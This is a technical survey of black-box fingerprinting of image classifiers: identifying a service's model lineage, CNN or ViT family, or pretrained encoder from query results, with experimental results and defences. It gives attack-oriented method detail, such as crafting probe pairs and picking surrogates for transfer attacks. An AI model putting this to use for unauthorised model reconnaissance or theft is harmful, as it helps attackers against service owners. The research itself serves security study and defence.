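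Suppose the attacker sends 100 photographs, and the target and a known model each get 50 right. If they are right on the same 50, the distance is 0. If they are both right on only 25, as expected by chance, the distance is 1. If they are both right on 40 and both wrong on 40, it is about 0.72, so a model can agree with the target on 80% of the photographs and still be quite far from it by this measure. With few queries, chance fluctuations can bring the distance between unrelated models below 1, so the attacker needs many more queries than in the simpler case.

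Detection depends heavily on the choice of photographs. Almost every model gets an easy photograph right, and answers to a very difficult one are close to random, so neither kind helps much. With 100 photographs drawn at random from the pool, Maho and colleagues detected 79.4% of lineage members at a false alarm rate of 5%. Detection rose to 91.1% when the suspected model was right on 30% of the photographs and wrong on 70%. It reached 95.2% with photographs on which the attacker's models disagreed most, but choosing these requires the answers of many models, not just the suspected one. A set of photographs that the suspected model gets entirely wrong is useless for this method, because the model's record is then a row of zeros with no pattern to compare.

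### Thresholds and abstention

The attacker accepts a match only if the distance is below a threshold. The attacker measures distances between models known to be unrelated and sets the threshold so that only 5% of those distances fall below it. This limits false alarms but not misses, because a variant can be about as accurate as the original and still make different mistakes. Maho and colleagues show that accuracy alone puts no useful upper limit on the distance between the two models.

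With this threshold and the 30/70 mix of photographs, detection reached 95% after 160 queries when the target returned only its top label.

For identification, the attacker computes the distance to every known model and names the nearest one if its distance is below the threshold, and otherwise abstains. To test this, Maho and colleagues repeatedly removed five of the 35 models from the attacker's list and used their lineages as unknown targets. They set the threshold so that the attacker wrongly named a model for 5% of these targets. When the target's lineage was on the list, the attacker identified it correctly 81.3% of the time with 100 queries and 91.8% with 500.

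After about 300 queries, the attacker no longer confused known lineages with each other but still abstained in about 10% of cases. When the target's lineage was on the list, an attacker who always named the nearest model was right 92.8% of the time with 100 queries and 98.2% with 500.

Abstaining, which the kennen metamodel cannot do, is useful because it tells the attacker to keep using a mixed ensemble of surrogates.

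The reliability of a match also depends on how many services use models from the list. Suppose only one target in ten does. With 500 queries, the attacker would correctly name about 9.2% of all targets and wrongly name about 4.5%, so roughly one name in three would be wrong. An attacker can reduce this risk by setting a stricter threshold, though it will then abstain more often, or by testing whether attacks computed on the named model fool the target.

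### Why extra labels help less with unknown variants

In the simpler case, a longer list of labels greatly reduced the number of queries needed, but with unknown variants it increased that number in the 2022 experiments. Detection reached 95% after 160 queries with one label, 200 with three and 250 with five. The effect on identification was larger. With 100 queries, the success rate was 81.3% with one label, 37.6% with three and 48.0% with five.

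Maho and colleagues attribute this to the number of frequencies the attacker has to estimate, one for each combination of $z$ and $y$. There are four combinations with one label, 16 with three and 36 with five. The same 100 answers give a much rougher estimate of 36 frequencies than of four.

The comparison also ignores most of the information in the extra labels. It uses only the position of the reference label, whereas elimination compares the complete lists. This simplification is hard to avoid because a few hundred queries are too few for reliable statistics on $10^{15}$ possible lists.

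A later version of the work, *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2023), weakens the finding by showing that extra labels can help detection even with unknown variants. It divides the mutual information by the joint entropy $H(Z,Y)$ instead of the smaller of the two separate entropies. With this change, detection reached 95% after 150 queries with one label, 110 with three and 140 with five. One label still worked best for identifying the lineage.

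Returning only the top label is a much weaker defence here than it was for the digit classifiers in the kennen experiments, because ImageNet classifiers make many mistakes and the pattern of those mistakes is enough to identify the model.

### Randomised smoothing and other modifications

Some modifications hide a model better than others. The table shows the share of variants that Maho and colleagues detected in 2022 with 100 queries and a 5% false alarm rate. They used the photographs on which known models disagreed most. The last column gives results for IPGuard, an earlier method that alters images until they lie close to the known model's boundary between two labels.

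| Modification | Ordinary photographs | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| Storing weights at half precision | 100% | 100% |
| Equalising the picture's contrast | 100% | 27.3% |
| JPEG compression | 98.8% | 100% |
| Reducing the number of colours | 99.4% | 9.2% |
| Pruning all layers | 93.7% | 72.7% |
| Pruning convolutional filters | 100% | 89.2% |
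| Pruning the last layer | 100% | 100% |
| Randomised smoothing | 85.6% | 26.1% |

Randomised smoothing was the modification that made models hardest to identify from ordinary photographs. The provider makes many copies of each picture, adds different random noise to each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Noise is most likely to change the answer when a picture lies close to a boundary between labels. These pictures also best distinguish one model from another, so smoothing weakens the link between the variant's mistakes and the original's. With photographs drawn at random, the detection rate for smoothed models was only 48.7%.

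Using smoothing to hide a model takes a lot of computation. Maho and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per picture, so the provider would have to run the model 100 times for every answer. Even then, an attacker with well-chosen photographs would detect most variants.

IPGuard relies on the exact position of the boundaries, which fine-tuning and smoothing both shift. Its failures may be partly due to Maho and colleagues' implementation, which replaced the original method of altering images with a faster one they considered similar.

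### Copies trained on another model's answers

Later work confirms that ordinary photographs are good queries and shows where they fail. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) tested an even simpler method. They chose photographs that the known model mislabels and checked whether the suspect model gave the same wrong labels. This uses information that Maho and colleagues' distance discards, such as whether two models that both mislabel a fox call it the same wrong animal.

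With 100 queries and a 5% false alarm rate, the method recognised all exact copies, fine-tuned copies and copies with less precise weights, and 91% of pruned copies. Much more complicated fingerprints did about equally well. Godinot and colleagues conclude that recognising such lightly modified copies is largely a solved problem.

Copies trained on the original's answers are harder to recognise. The simple method found 78% of copies trained on the original's scores and 46% of those trained only on its labels. Training a model on another model's answers to transfer its behaviour is called distillation.

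Methods from 2026 still do not reliably detect distilled copies. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared six fingerprinting methods on a classifier of pet photographs in *UniReFP*. They measured the AUC, the probability that a copy gets a higher similarity score than an unrelated model; guessing gives 0.5. Five of the six methods had a perfect AUC of 1 for fine-tuned copies, but AUCs for distilled copies ranged from 0.36 to 0.73.

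Distillation is a further problem for an attacker who wants to identify the architecture. According to *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026), a distilled copy has a different structure from the original. If a provider distils a public ViT into a small CNN, an attacker who correctly matches the CNN to that ViT would still infer the wrong architecture family.

Adversarial training may also hide a model's origin. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* describes it as a particular threat to methods that use adversarial examples as queries. Maho and colleagues did not test adversarially trained variants, so their results do not show how well ordinary photographs would identify them. This matters to an attacker because providers have a reason to use adversarial training anyway.

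### Altered queries are easier to notice

Altered images can be recognized as test queries, a problem that ordinary photographs largely avoid. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) studied five methods that model owners use to check whether a hosting company has tampered with their model. These methods query the model with images chosen or altered so that even a small change to the model is likely to change the answer. Hoque and colleagues prove that the more sensitive these images are to such changes, compared with normal pictures, the easier they are, at least in principle, to tell apart from normal traffic.

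They then built detectors that a dishonest host could use to spot the owner's queries. If the host knew which method the owner was using, the detectors separated that method's queries from genuine pictures with an average AUC of at least 0.989. They worked well on both CNNs tested (ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3) and on a ViT-B/16. When the host recognised a query, it could hide the tampering by answering with the original model. Against such a host, all five methods needed more queries than ordinary pictures would have.

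Hoque and colleagues studied tampering rather than identification, but a provider that wanted to hide its model could use a similar filter. An attacker who sent ordinary photographs would be harder to block, because each query could have come from a genuine customer. But difficult photographs are the most informative, so the attacker might stand out by sending an unusual number of them.

### Models the attacker does not have

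All these methods compare the target with models that the attacker already has. Maho and colleagues assume that the provider has not trained an accurate model from scratch, because neither detection nor identification would be possible if it had. If a company trains its own ResNet-50 on private data, the attacker can at best expect the method to abstain.

In tests on the public ResNet-50s and EfficientNets, the attacker could tell apart separately trained versions of the same design. The fingerprint therefore belongs to the checkpoint rather than the architecture, which is why knowing the design is not enough. The identification tests did not address whether two versions of the same design resemble each other more than a CNN resembles a ViT.

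An attacker might also mistake a private model for a known one. *Holmes* (2025) examines dataset inference, a fingerprinting method that looks for signs that a suspect model has benefited from the known model's training data. The method tends to wrongly flag models whose training data merely resemble the known model's. The distance by Maho and colleagues works differently, but it also relies on unrelated models making independent mistakes. In the 2023 version, they found that this was not quite true for randomly chosen photographs, because different models tend to classify the same pictures correctly.

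Recent tests of false alarms also provide little evidence about a mixed population of CNNs and ViTs. For its image classification test, *LiteGuard* (2026) used unrelated models with nine designs, all convolutional, including ResNets, MobileNets, EfficientNets and DenseNets.

An attacker may be unable to identify even a known model if the provider has adapted it to a new task. Maho and colleagues assume that the target and the known model choose from the same set of labels. Geng and colleagues partly removed this restriction by converting different kinds of output into a list of the objects in the picture. Their method almost perfectly recognised classifiers that had been turned into object detectors or into segmentation models, which label every pixel, but the old and new tasks covered the same kinds of object. If a company replaces the labels with its own, the attacker has to identify the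 pretrained encoder instead.

The method by Maho and colleagues also needs a target that makes mistakes. If a filter sorts pictures into two easy categories and is almost always right, it gives nearly the same answers as any other accurate filter, whatever model it uses.

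## Separating the effect of architecture from the effect of training data

An attacker whose target is not on any list of known models can still try to work out from the target's answers whether it is a CNN or a ViT. The obvious method is to collect public models of both families and train a metamodel to tell them apart. But public CNNs and ViTs often differ in training data and recipe as well as in design. Suppose all the ViTs were trained on 14 million images and all the CNNs on one million. The metamodel could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting signs of the larger dataset, and it would then misclassify a CNN trained on 14 million images as a ViT.

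Much of the evidence on this problem comes from researchers comparing machine vision with human vision, who needed a way to tell whether two systems make the same mistakes.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, which measures whether two classifiers get the same pictures wrong more often than chance would produce. A picture counts as an agreement if both classifiers are right or both are wrong, whatever labels they return. If the classifiers have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ and their mistakes are independent, the expected share of agreements is

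$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Cohen's kappa, a statistic borrowed from the social sciences, compares this with the observed share $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Kappa is 1 if the two classifiers are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two classifiers each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures. If they are actually both right on 75 and both wrong on 15, they agree on 90%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

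*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) derives a simple interpretation of kappa for two equally accurate classifiers. A kappa of 0.69 would result if one classifier copied the other's outcome, right or wrong, on 69% of the pictures and decided independently on the rest.

Kappa is harder to interpret when the two classifiers' accuracies differ, because the difference limits its maximum value. If one classifier is right on 80% of the pictures and the other on 40%, they can agree on at most 60%, and kappa cannot exceed 0.29. Kappa is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 pictures.

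### CNNs of different designs make similar mistakes

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 CNNs, all trained on ImageNet. The networks made few mistakes on ordinary photographs, so most of the tests used unusual pictures: line drawings, silhouettes, and "cue conflict" images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks had to sort each picture into one of 16 broad categories, such as "dog" or "chair".

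Kappa was somewhat higher on average for pairs from the same series, but it was high for nearly all pairs. The highest value, 0.793, was for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which belong to different series and have 121 and 18 layers. Even CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops modelled on the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.711 with an ordinary ResNet-50 on the cue conflict images.

An attacker who knew only which pictures the target got right would therefore have had little evidence of its series. The kennen metamodel did identify the series of photograph classifiers, but it used their full scores, not just which answers were right. Those classifiers were also all trained on ImageNet, so differences in data cannot explain the metamodel's success, although differences in training recipe might.

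### Changing the data and changing the design

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models, including ViTs, on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual pictures. It suggested that networks make similar mistakes because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. A shortcut is a feature, such as a texture, that predicts the label in the training pictures but is unreliable elsewhere. If this explanation is right, changing the training data should alter a network's mistakes more than changing its design.

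To test this, they compared a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks. These included a second ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which the style of a painting replaces each picture's original texture, and BagNet-9, a CNN that can use only very small patches of the picture. The table gives kappa for each comparison, and the averages are simple means of the five values.

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylised pictures | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict | Average |
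|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ViT-S (a small ViT) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The two ResNet-50s made less similar mistakes than ResNet-50 and VGG-16 did, as predicted. They also made less similar mistakes than ResNet-50 and the ViT did on four of the five sets. On silhouettes, the values are too close to distinguish because that set has only 160 pictures.

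The result does not show that data always matter more than design. Stylized-ImageNet is an extreme change meant to stop networks from relying on texture, and two companies' photo collections would probably differ much less. A difference in accuracy may also explain part of the effect, particularly on the stylised test pictures, where the network trained on such pictures should do much better than the standard one. The low values for BagNet-9 show that design can matter a great deal too. But BagNet-9 is a CNN like ResNet-50, and its mistakes were less like ResNet-50's than the ViT's were on every set, so the similarity of two networks' mistakes is a poor guide to whether they belong to the same family.

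The ViT's kappa with ResNet-50 was lower than VGG-16's on all five sets. Each architecture family may make characteristic mistakes, but there are other possible explanations. The ViT came from a different software library, whose developers may have used another training recipe. Geirhos and colleagues also found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone were more accurate on unusual pictures than standard CNNs, and a difference in accuracy lowers the maximum possible kappa.

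On the sketches, most of the 52 models, including ViTs, adversarially trained CNNs and CNNs trained without labels, made similar mistakes. Some models trained on much more data, including CNNs trained on 940 million pictures and a version of CLIP with a ViT encoder, made noticeably different mistakes. An attacker who took unusual mistakes as evidence of a ViT would have been wrong about those CNNs.

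### How the errors of ViTs and ResNets differ

In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) made the comparison fairer by using four ViTs and a ResNet all trained on the same two datasets, the full ImageNet-21K collection and its 1,000-category subset. They compared each network's mistakes on cue conflict images with people's mistakes.

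Besides kappa, they used two measures based on the distribution of errors. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of a network's and a person's mistakes that fall into each type, and let $m$ be the average of the two distributions. The Jensen-Shannon distance between them is

$$JS(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(D(p\,\|\,m)+D(q\,\|\,m)\big)},\qquad D(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

The class-wise distance groups mistakes by the true category, which gives 16 types. The inter-class distance groups them by both the true category and the wrong label, which gives 16 × 15 = 240 types. If one classifier labels every dog "cat" and another labels every dog "bear", and neither makes other mistakes, their class-wise distance is 0 but their inter-class distance is as large as possible.

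The ViTs' mistakes were more like people's than the ResNet's were by kappa and by the class-wise distance, but less like people's by the inter-class distance. The ViTs also relied more on shape and less on texture. The two kinds of network therefore made measurably different mistakes, and the wrong labels they chose gave information that a record of right and wrong answers did not. Tuli and colleagues compared each network with people rather than with the other networks, so their results do not show how much the ViTs' mistakes differed from the ResNet's.

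Tuli and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest ViT and the ResNet on rotated, blurred, recoloured and otherwise altered pictures. The ResNet's mistakes became significantly less like people's, as measured by kappa, while the ViT's did not change significantly. Both networks came to rely more on shape. A metamodel that used shape preference to identify ViTs could therefore mistake a ResNet trained with a modern recipe for a ViT.

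### Probing with partly hidden pictures

An attacker can also learn about a classifier by hiding parts of a picture and seeing how the answer changes. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) did this with 13 ImageNet models of similar size and accuracy. They divided each picture into 49 squares and searched for the smallest sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the model's original confidence when the rest were blurred. They then removed more squares one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half the confidence.

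| Models | Smaller sets that keep at least half the confidence |
|---|---|
| Five ResNet and VGG networks | 297–592 |
| Four transformers trained without distillation | 2,408–7,268 |
| Three transformers distilled from a CNN | 254–468 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 5,360 |

The count separates the ResNets and VGG from the undistilled transformers by a wide margin, but it is not a reliable sign of the architecture family. ConvNeXt is a CNN with design choices borrowed from transformers, and its count falls within the transformer range. Distillation moved the counts of two transformers toward those of the ResNets and VGG. DeiT-S had a count of 2,408 after ordinary training and 468 after training that also used a CNN's answers. For PiT-S, distillation reduced the count from 3,862 to 334.

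Jiang and colleagues traced most of the difference to the type of normalisation. Networks with batch normalisation, which is common in CNNs, had lower counts than networks with layer normalisation, which is common in transformers. Whether a network used convolution or self-attention mattered less. An attacker using this test would therefore mainly be detecting the type of normalisation, and could misidentify a CNN or ViT that uses the type less common in its family.

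The method needs confidence scores and many queries per picture. A related method needs only the top label. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for roughly the smallest set of pixels that still produced the original label when they masked the rest of the picture. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the average set covered 23–25% of the picture for three Inception networks, 13–14% for three ResNets, 10–16% for three ViTs, 5–8% for three ConvNeXts and 5–7% for three models from EVA, a series of large ViTs.

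These differences between series were statistically significant, but they did not follow the division between convolutional networks and transformers. The ConvNeXts were close to the EVA transformers and far from the Inception networks, although ConvNeXt and Inception are both convolutional. The ranges for ResNets and ViTs overlapped. The models also differed in size and pretraining data, and Kelly and colleagues did not separate their effects from the effect of architecture.

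### Inferring attributes when the training data are unknown

Much of what Kennen's metamodel had learned was evidently specific to the data, because Kennen's accuracy fell almost to chance when the target had been trained on a different type of image. Li and colleagues' method, DREAM, looks for patterns that depend on a network's design or training procedure and stay the same when the data change.

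The attacker needs to know which categories the target can return but not which pictures it was trained on. The attacker collects pictures of the same categories in several styles, or domains, and trains thousands of networks on each. In the main experiment, the domains were photographs, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Li and colleagues treated each domain in turn as the target's training domain and trained the metamodel on 5,000 networks from each of the other two. The networks were small CNNs that varied in nine attributes, including the number of layers, the filter size, the optimisation algorithm and the use of batch normalisation.

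Every network classifies the same 100 pictures and returns full scores. A "generator" network $G$ then converts these scores into a shorter list of 128 features. For each domain $j$, another network, the discriminator $D^j$, estimates the probability that a list of features came from a classifier trained on that domain. The generator and the discriminators train against each other:

$$\min_G\max_{D^j}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim O^j}\big[\log D^j(G(x))\big]+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb E_{x\sim O^i}\big[\log\big(1-D^j(G(x))\big)\big]$$

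$O^j$ is the collection of outputs from classifiers trained on domain $j$. The discriminator is trained to increase the expression by recognising its own domain, and the generator is trained to decrease it by producing features that reveal as little as possible about the domain. At the same time, a metamodel for each attribute learns to predict that attribute from the features, so the generator cannot discard all the information.

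DREAM's average accuracy over the nine attributes was 52.4% when the target had learned from photographs, 48.7% for cartoons and 51.5% for sketches, compared with 39.8% for guessing. In a second experiment, with four collections of handwritten digits as the domains, average accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 56.9%. Over all seven tests, DREAM beat guessing by about 12 percentage points on average. A version of kennen trained on the same mixture of domains beat guessing by about seven points, so a good part of the improvement comes from the varied training collection.

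These predictions are weak. DREAM identified the number of convolutional layers, from three options, with 38% to 44% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Batch normalisation was usually the easiest attribute to detect, with 60% to 91% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in the networks' own accuracy could explain some of this. In the 2023 version of the work, Li and colleagues reported that the median accuracies of networks with and without batch normalisation differed by about seven points on photographs, five on cartoons and one on sketches. But of the three, DREAM detected batch normalisation best in networks trained on sketches, where this gap was smallest, so it must have used something besides the target's accuracy.

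The attacker's networks do not need to have learned exactly the same categories as the target. When they had learned only five of the target's seven categories, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points, to 50.0%.

Even an imperfect prediction of a model's architecture can help in copying the model. Li and colleagues trained copies of a digit classifier by querying it, without access to its training data. The copies reached 68.5% accuracy with the target's own architecture, 62.8% with the architecture that DREAM inferred and 45.9% with a random one. The experiment used a single small target, so the size of the gain may differ for larger classifiers.

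The extended 2024 version added a test on ViTs. The attacker's networks were small ViTs trained on photographs and cartoons, and the targets were ViTs trained on sketches.

| Attribute | Options | Guessing | Kennen variant | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size | 4 | 25.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| Number of transformer layers | 9 | 11.1% | 16.3% | 20.4% |
| Number of attention heads | 6 | 16.7% | 25.5% | 31.3% |
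| Average of all eight attributes | | 27.9% | 42.1% | 47.2% |

Patch size was much easier to infer than the number of layers or attention heads (separate copies of the self-attention step that run side by side within a layer), and DREAM was hardly better at inferring it than the kennen variant. DREAM averaged about 19 points above guessing on ViTs and about 18 points above guessing on sketch-trained CNNs with a similarly wide range of options, so ViTs do not seem to be much easier or harder to examine in this way.

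The ViT test assumes that the attacker already knows whether the target is a CNN or a ViT. Li and colleagues trained one metamodel on CNNs and another on ViTs, and neither had to classify the target's family. An attacker who chose the wrong metamodel would still get a prediction for every attribute, such as a patch size for a network that has no patches.

### Telling a CNN from a ViT with the data held fixed

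No published experiment appears to have measured how well a CNN can be told from a ViT by its answers alone when both families are trained on the same data. Such an experiment would be a modest extension of DREAM. Researchers would train many CNNs and ViTs on each of several datasets, using the same recipes for both families, and add the family to the list of attributes to predict. They would also need to hold out whole model series as targets and match accuracies, since a metamodel could otherwise succeed by recognising a familiar design or a more accurate network. Computing time is not a serious obstacle for small networks. Li and colleagues put the training time for their 13,000 object classifiers at about 45 days on one GPU.

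The closest available result comes from a test that uses adversarial examples instead of ordinary answers. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares 69 ImageNet models with accuracies between 79% and 83%, excluding those trained on extra data or by distillation. Two models counted as similar if adversarial examples made on each often fooled the other. Of 13 design features, the basic type of architecture contributed most to this similarity. With data and accuracy roughly fixed, design therefore clearly affects a network's behaviour, at least under attack. However, the training recipes still varied and could explain part of the effect.

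Hwang and colleagues also found exceptions when they sorted the models into ten groups by similarity. ConvNeXt-T landed in a group made up mostly of transformers, and a ViT with unusually large patches (32 by 32 pixels) landed among CNNs. An outsider cannot run the full test, because it requires adversarial examples made on the target. They could run half of it by making examples on their own CNNs and ViTs and checking which ones fool the target, but Hwang and colleagues did not test how well that would identify the target's family.

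An attacker who confuses architecture with training data or recipe can still guess a model's family correctly. If most deployed ViTs have larger training sets and layer normalisation, and most deployed CNNs do not, an attacker who detects either feature will usually guess right. The guess will tend to fail for models that break this pattern, such as distilled transformers and ConvNeXts. Some of these mistakes may do little harm to the attack. An attacker who mistakes ConvNeXt-T for a transformer would choose transformers as surrogates, and several transformers are among the models most similar to it by Hwang and colleagues' measure.

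## Finding the pretrained encoder behind a customised classifier

A company that needs its own categories can usually download a pretrained encoder instead of training a whole network. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The company then trains a small classifier, or head, on the embeddings of its own labelled pictures. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of public pretrained models as standard practice in classification, image retrieval and depth estimation.

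Fingerprinting whole models fails here because a service that sorts parcels into "damaged" and "undamaged" shares no labels with the public model. The attacker can't rebuild the service's head either, because the pictures used to train it are private.

The encoder is still detectable, because the head receives only the embedding. Let $f$ be the encoder and $h$ the head, so the service returns $g(x)=h(f(x))$. If two pictures have the same embedding, $f(x)=f(x')$, then $g(x)=g(x')$ whatever the head does. Under another encoder, the two pictures would normally have different embeddings, and the answers would agree only by chance. The attacker can therefore prepare pairs of pictures that look different but have the same embedding under a candidate encoder, and check whether the service gives both pictures the same label, without needing to know what the label means.

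### Matching pairs of pictures

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, showed that the pretrained encoder can be identified even when the service returns only its top label. The candidates were seven convolutional encoders, including two AlexNets from different software libraries. For each candidate, they took ordinary photographs and used the encoder's gradients to compute a second picture with nearly the same embedding as each photograph. They then tested these pairs on 126 classifiers built on the seven encoders for six tasks. With 50 pairs per candidate, the candidate whose pairs most often received matching labels was the correct encoder every time.

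Cases where no candidate encoder fitted were harder. The method correctly named no encoder for 13 of 18 classifiers built on an unlisted encoder and 31 of 36 trained from scratch, but wrongly named one for the other ten.

Chance matches are the main source of error. If a classifier puts most unfamiliar pictures into one category, nearly every pair matches, whichever encoder the pairs were prepared for. On one digit classifier built on VGG-19, 86% of the pairs prepared for an AlexNet matched. Chen and colleagues therefore discarded the most frequent matching label and accepted a result only if at least seven matches remained. When the true encoder was on the list, every result that passed this check was correct.

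### How Pre-trained Encoder Inference works

In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to five CNNs and one ViT, assuming the attacker cannot see the candidates' weights. The CNNs were Hugging Face's and Microsoft's versions of ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, plus MobileNetV3, and the ViT was OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. The attacker can send pictures to each candidate and receive embeddings, as with Google's and Microsoft's paid embedding services.

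The attacker starts with ten ordinary photographs. For each photograph $x_j$ and each candidate $f_i$, they prepare five probe images. A probe starts as random noise, and the attacker changes it step by step to reduce its distance from the photograph's embedding:

$$L(x)=\|f_i(x)-f_i(x_j)\|_2^2$$

Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate the gradient of $L$ by trial:

$$\nabla L(x)\approx\frac{d}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{L(x+r\mu_s)-L(x-r\mu_s)}{2r}\,\mu_s$$

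Here $d$ is the number of colour values in the picture, each $\mu_s$ is a random direction and $r$ is the size of the trial change. With $S=100$ directions, each step takes 200 queries. Fifty probes with 100 steps each take a million queries per candidate, which Fu and colleagues estimate would cost about $100. All six encoders in the experiment are free to download, so an attacker could have avoided this cost by computing their gradients directly. The attacker can also reuse the probes against other services.

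The service itself receives far fewer queries: the ten photographs and 50 probes for each of six candidates, or 310 in all. A candidate's score $\zeta_i$ is the share of its 50 probes that get the same label as the photograph they imitate. The attacker then computes how far each score stands out from the average of all the candidates' scores:

$$z_i=\frac{\zeta_i-\text{mean}(\zeta)}{\text{SD}(\zeta)}$$

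If exactly one candidate has a $z_i$ above 1.7, the attacker names it. Otherwise the answer is that no candidate fits.

### Sixteen of eighteen services

Fu and colleagues used each encoder to build three services, one for each task: CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories), SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and Food-101 (101 kinds of dish). Each cell in the table gives the true encoder's score, followed by the highest score of any other candidate.

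| Encoder in the service | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (Hugging Face) | 52% / 2% | 58% / 16% | 32% / 0% |
| ResNet-50 (Hugging Face) | 50% / 16% | 46% / 30% | 16% / 8% |
| ResNet-34 (Microsoft) | 54% / 42% | 36% / 24% | 6% / 0% |
| ResNet-50 (Microsoft) | 46% / 22% | 30% / 24% (no name) | 4% / 0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 36% / 0% | 6% / 24% (no name) | 20% / 0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50% / 20% | 16% / 10% | 2% / 0% |

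The method identified the right encoder for 16 of the 18 services and gave no answer for the other two. It identified CLIP, the only ViT, on all three tasks. An attacker who identifies the encoder also learns the architecture family, without having to separate the effects of design and training data.

Both failures were on SVHN. The starting photographs show everyday scenes and objects, so a digit classifier has no sensible label for them, and its answers to the probes may be largely arbitrary. Chance matches also occurred on CIFAR-10. For the CLIP service, all five wrong candidates scored exactly 20%, as would happen if the service gave all their probes the same label and that label also fitted two of the ten photographs.

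The choice of head mattered little. When Fu and colleagues trained five new heads for each service, at least four of the five gave the same outcome in 16 of the 18 cases, and the method never returned a wrong encoder. For two services they also varied the head's depth from one layer to four, and the scores barely changed.

The method also worked on LLaVA-1.5, a model that gives text answers to questions about pictures. The candidates were seven ViTs from CLIP and its open-source counterpart, OpenCLIP. The attacker asked LLaVA to rate how similar each probe was to its photograph, instead of comparing labels. The ratings correctly identified the encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14 for 336-pixel pictures, even though the candidates included the same design for smaller pictures.

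### A name can rest on one match

The decision rule depends on how far a candidate's score stands out from the others, not on the number of matches. On Food-101, a single matching probe identified CLIP with a $z$-score of 2.04. MobileNetV3 had the same $z$-score on CIFAR-10, where it had 18 matches and the other candidates had none. With $N$ candidates, $z$ cannot exceed $(N-1)/\sqrt N$, which is 2.04 for six candidates and 1.5 for four, so the rule can never identify an encoder from a list of four or fewer.

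A single match can also mislead. Fu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the true encoder removed from the list, and the method selected a wrong one in one of six cases. In that case the service used Hugging Face's ResNet-34, and the only match among the remaining 250 probes belonged to Hugging Face's ResNet-50, which was enough for a $z$-score of 1.79. The published Food-101 scores imply another error if Hugging Face's ResNet-50 is removed from the list. The rule would then select Microsoft's ResNet-50, with four matches, which has the same design but different weights.

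Fu and colleagues put the false positive rate at 4.45%, but this is for one candidate judged against a known normal distribution. If the scores of unrelated candidates were normally distributed, the rule would wrongly name one of them about 3% of the time with five candidates and 12% with six. An attacker with a different number of candidates should adjust the threshold and also require a minimum number of matches, as Chen and colleagues did. The attacker would then miss some identifications, including CLIP on Food-101.

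### Hiding the encoder

In all 18 services the encoder's weights were unchanged, which is the easiest case for the attacker. Many companies also fine-tune the encoder. Chen and colleagues found that the attack's accuracy generally fell as the owner retrained more layers. The right candidate also stood out much less if the network used batch normalisation, probably because fine-tuning updates its stored averages. ViTs usually have layer normalisation, which stores none, so their fingerprints might survive fine-tuning better, but neither study tested this.

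Fu and colleagues found that compressing every incoming image as a JPEG defeated Pre-trained Encoder Inference on both services where they tried this defence. The attacker could get around it by enlarging the probes from 64×64 to 512×512 pixels.

Chen and colleagues tested two other defences on 21 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Without a defence, their method identified the encoder behind each one. Randomly cropping and resizing each picture reduced the number identified to 13, but also lowered the classifiers' average accuracy from 77.5% to 72.3%. Retraining the whole network to push its embeddings away from those of the public encoder reduced the number to seven, compared with three expected from guessing. Average accuracy rose slightly, to 79.1%, perhaps because the retraining also worked as fine-tuning. This looks like the better defence for an owner who can retrain the encoder.

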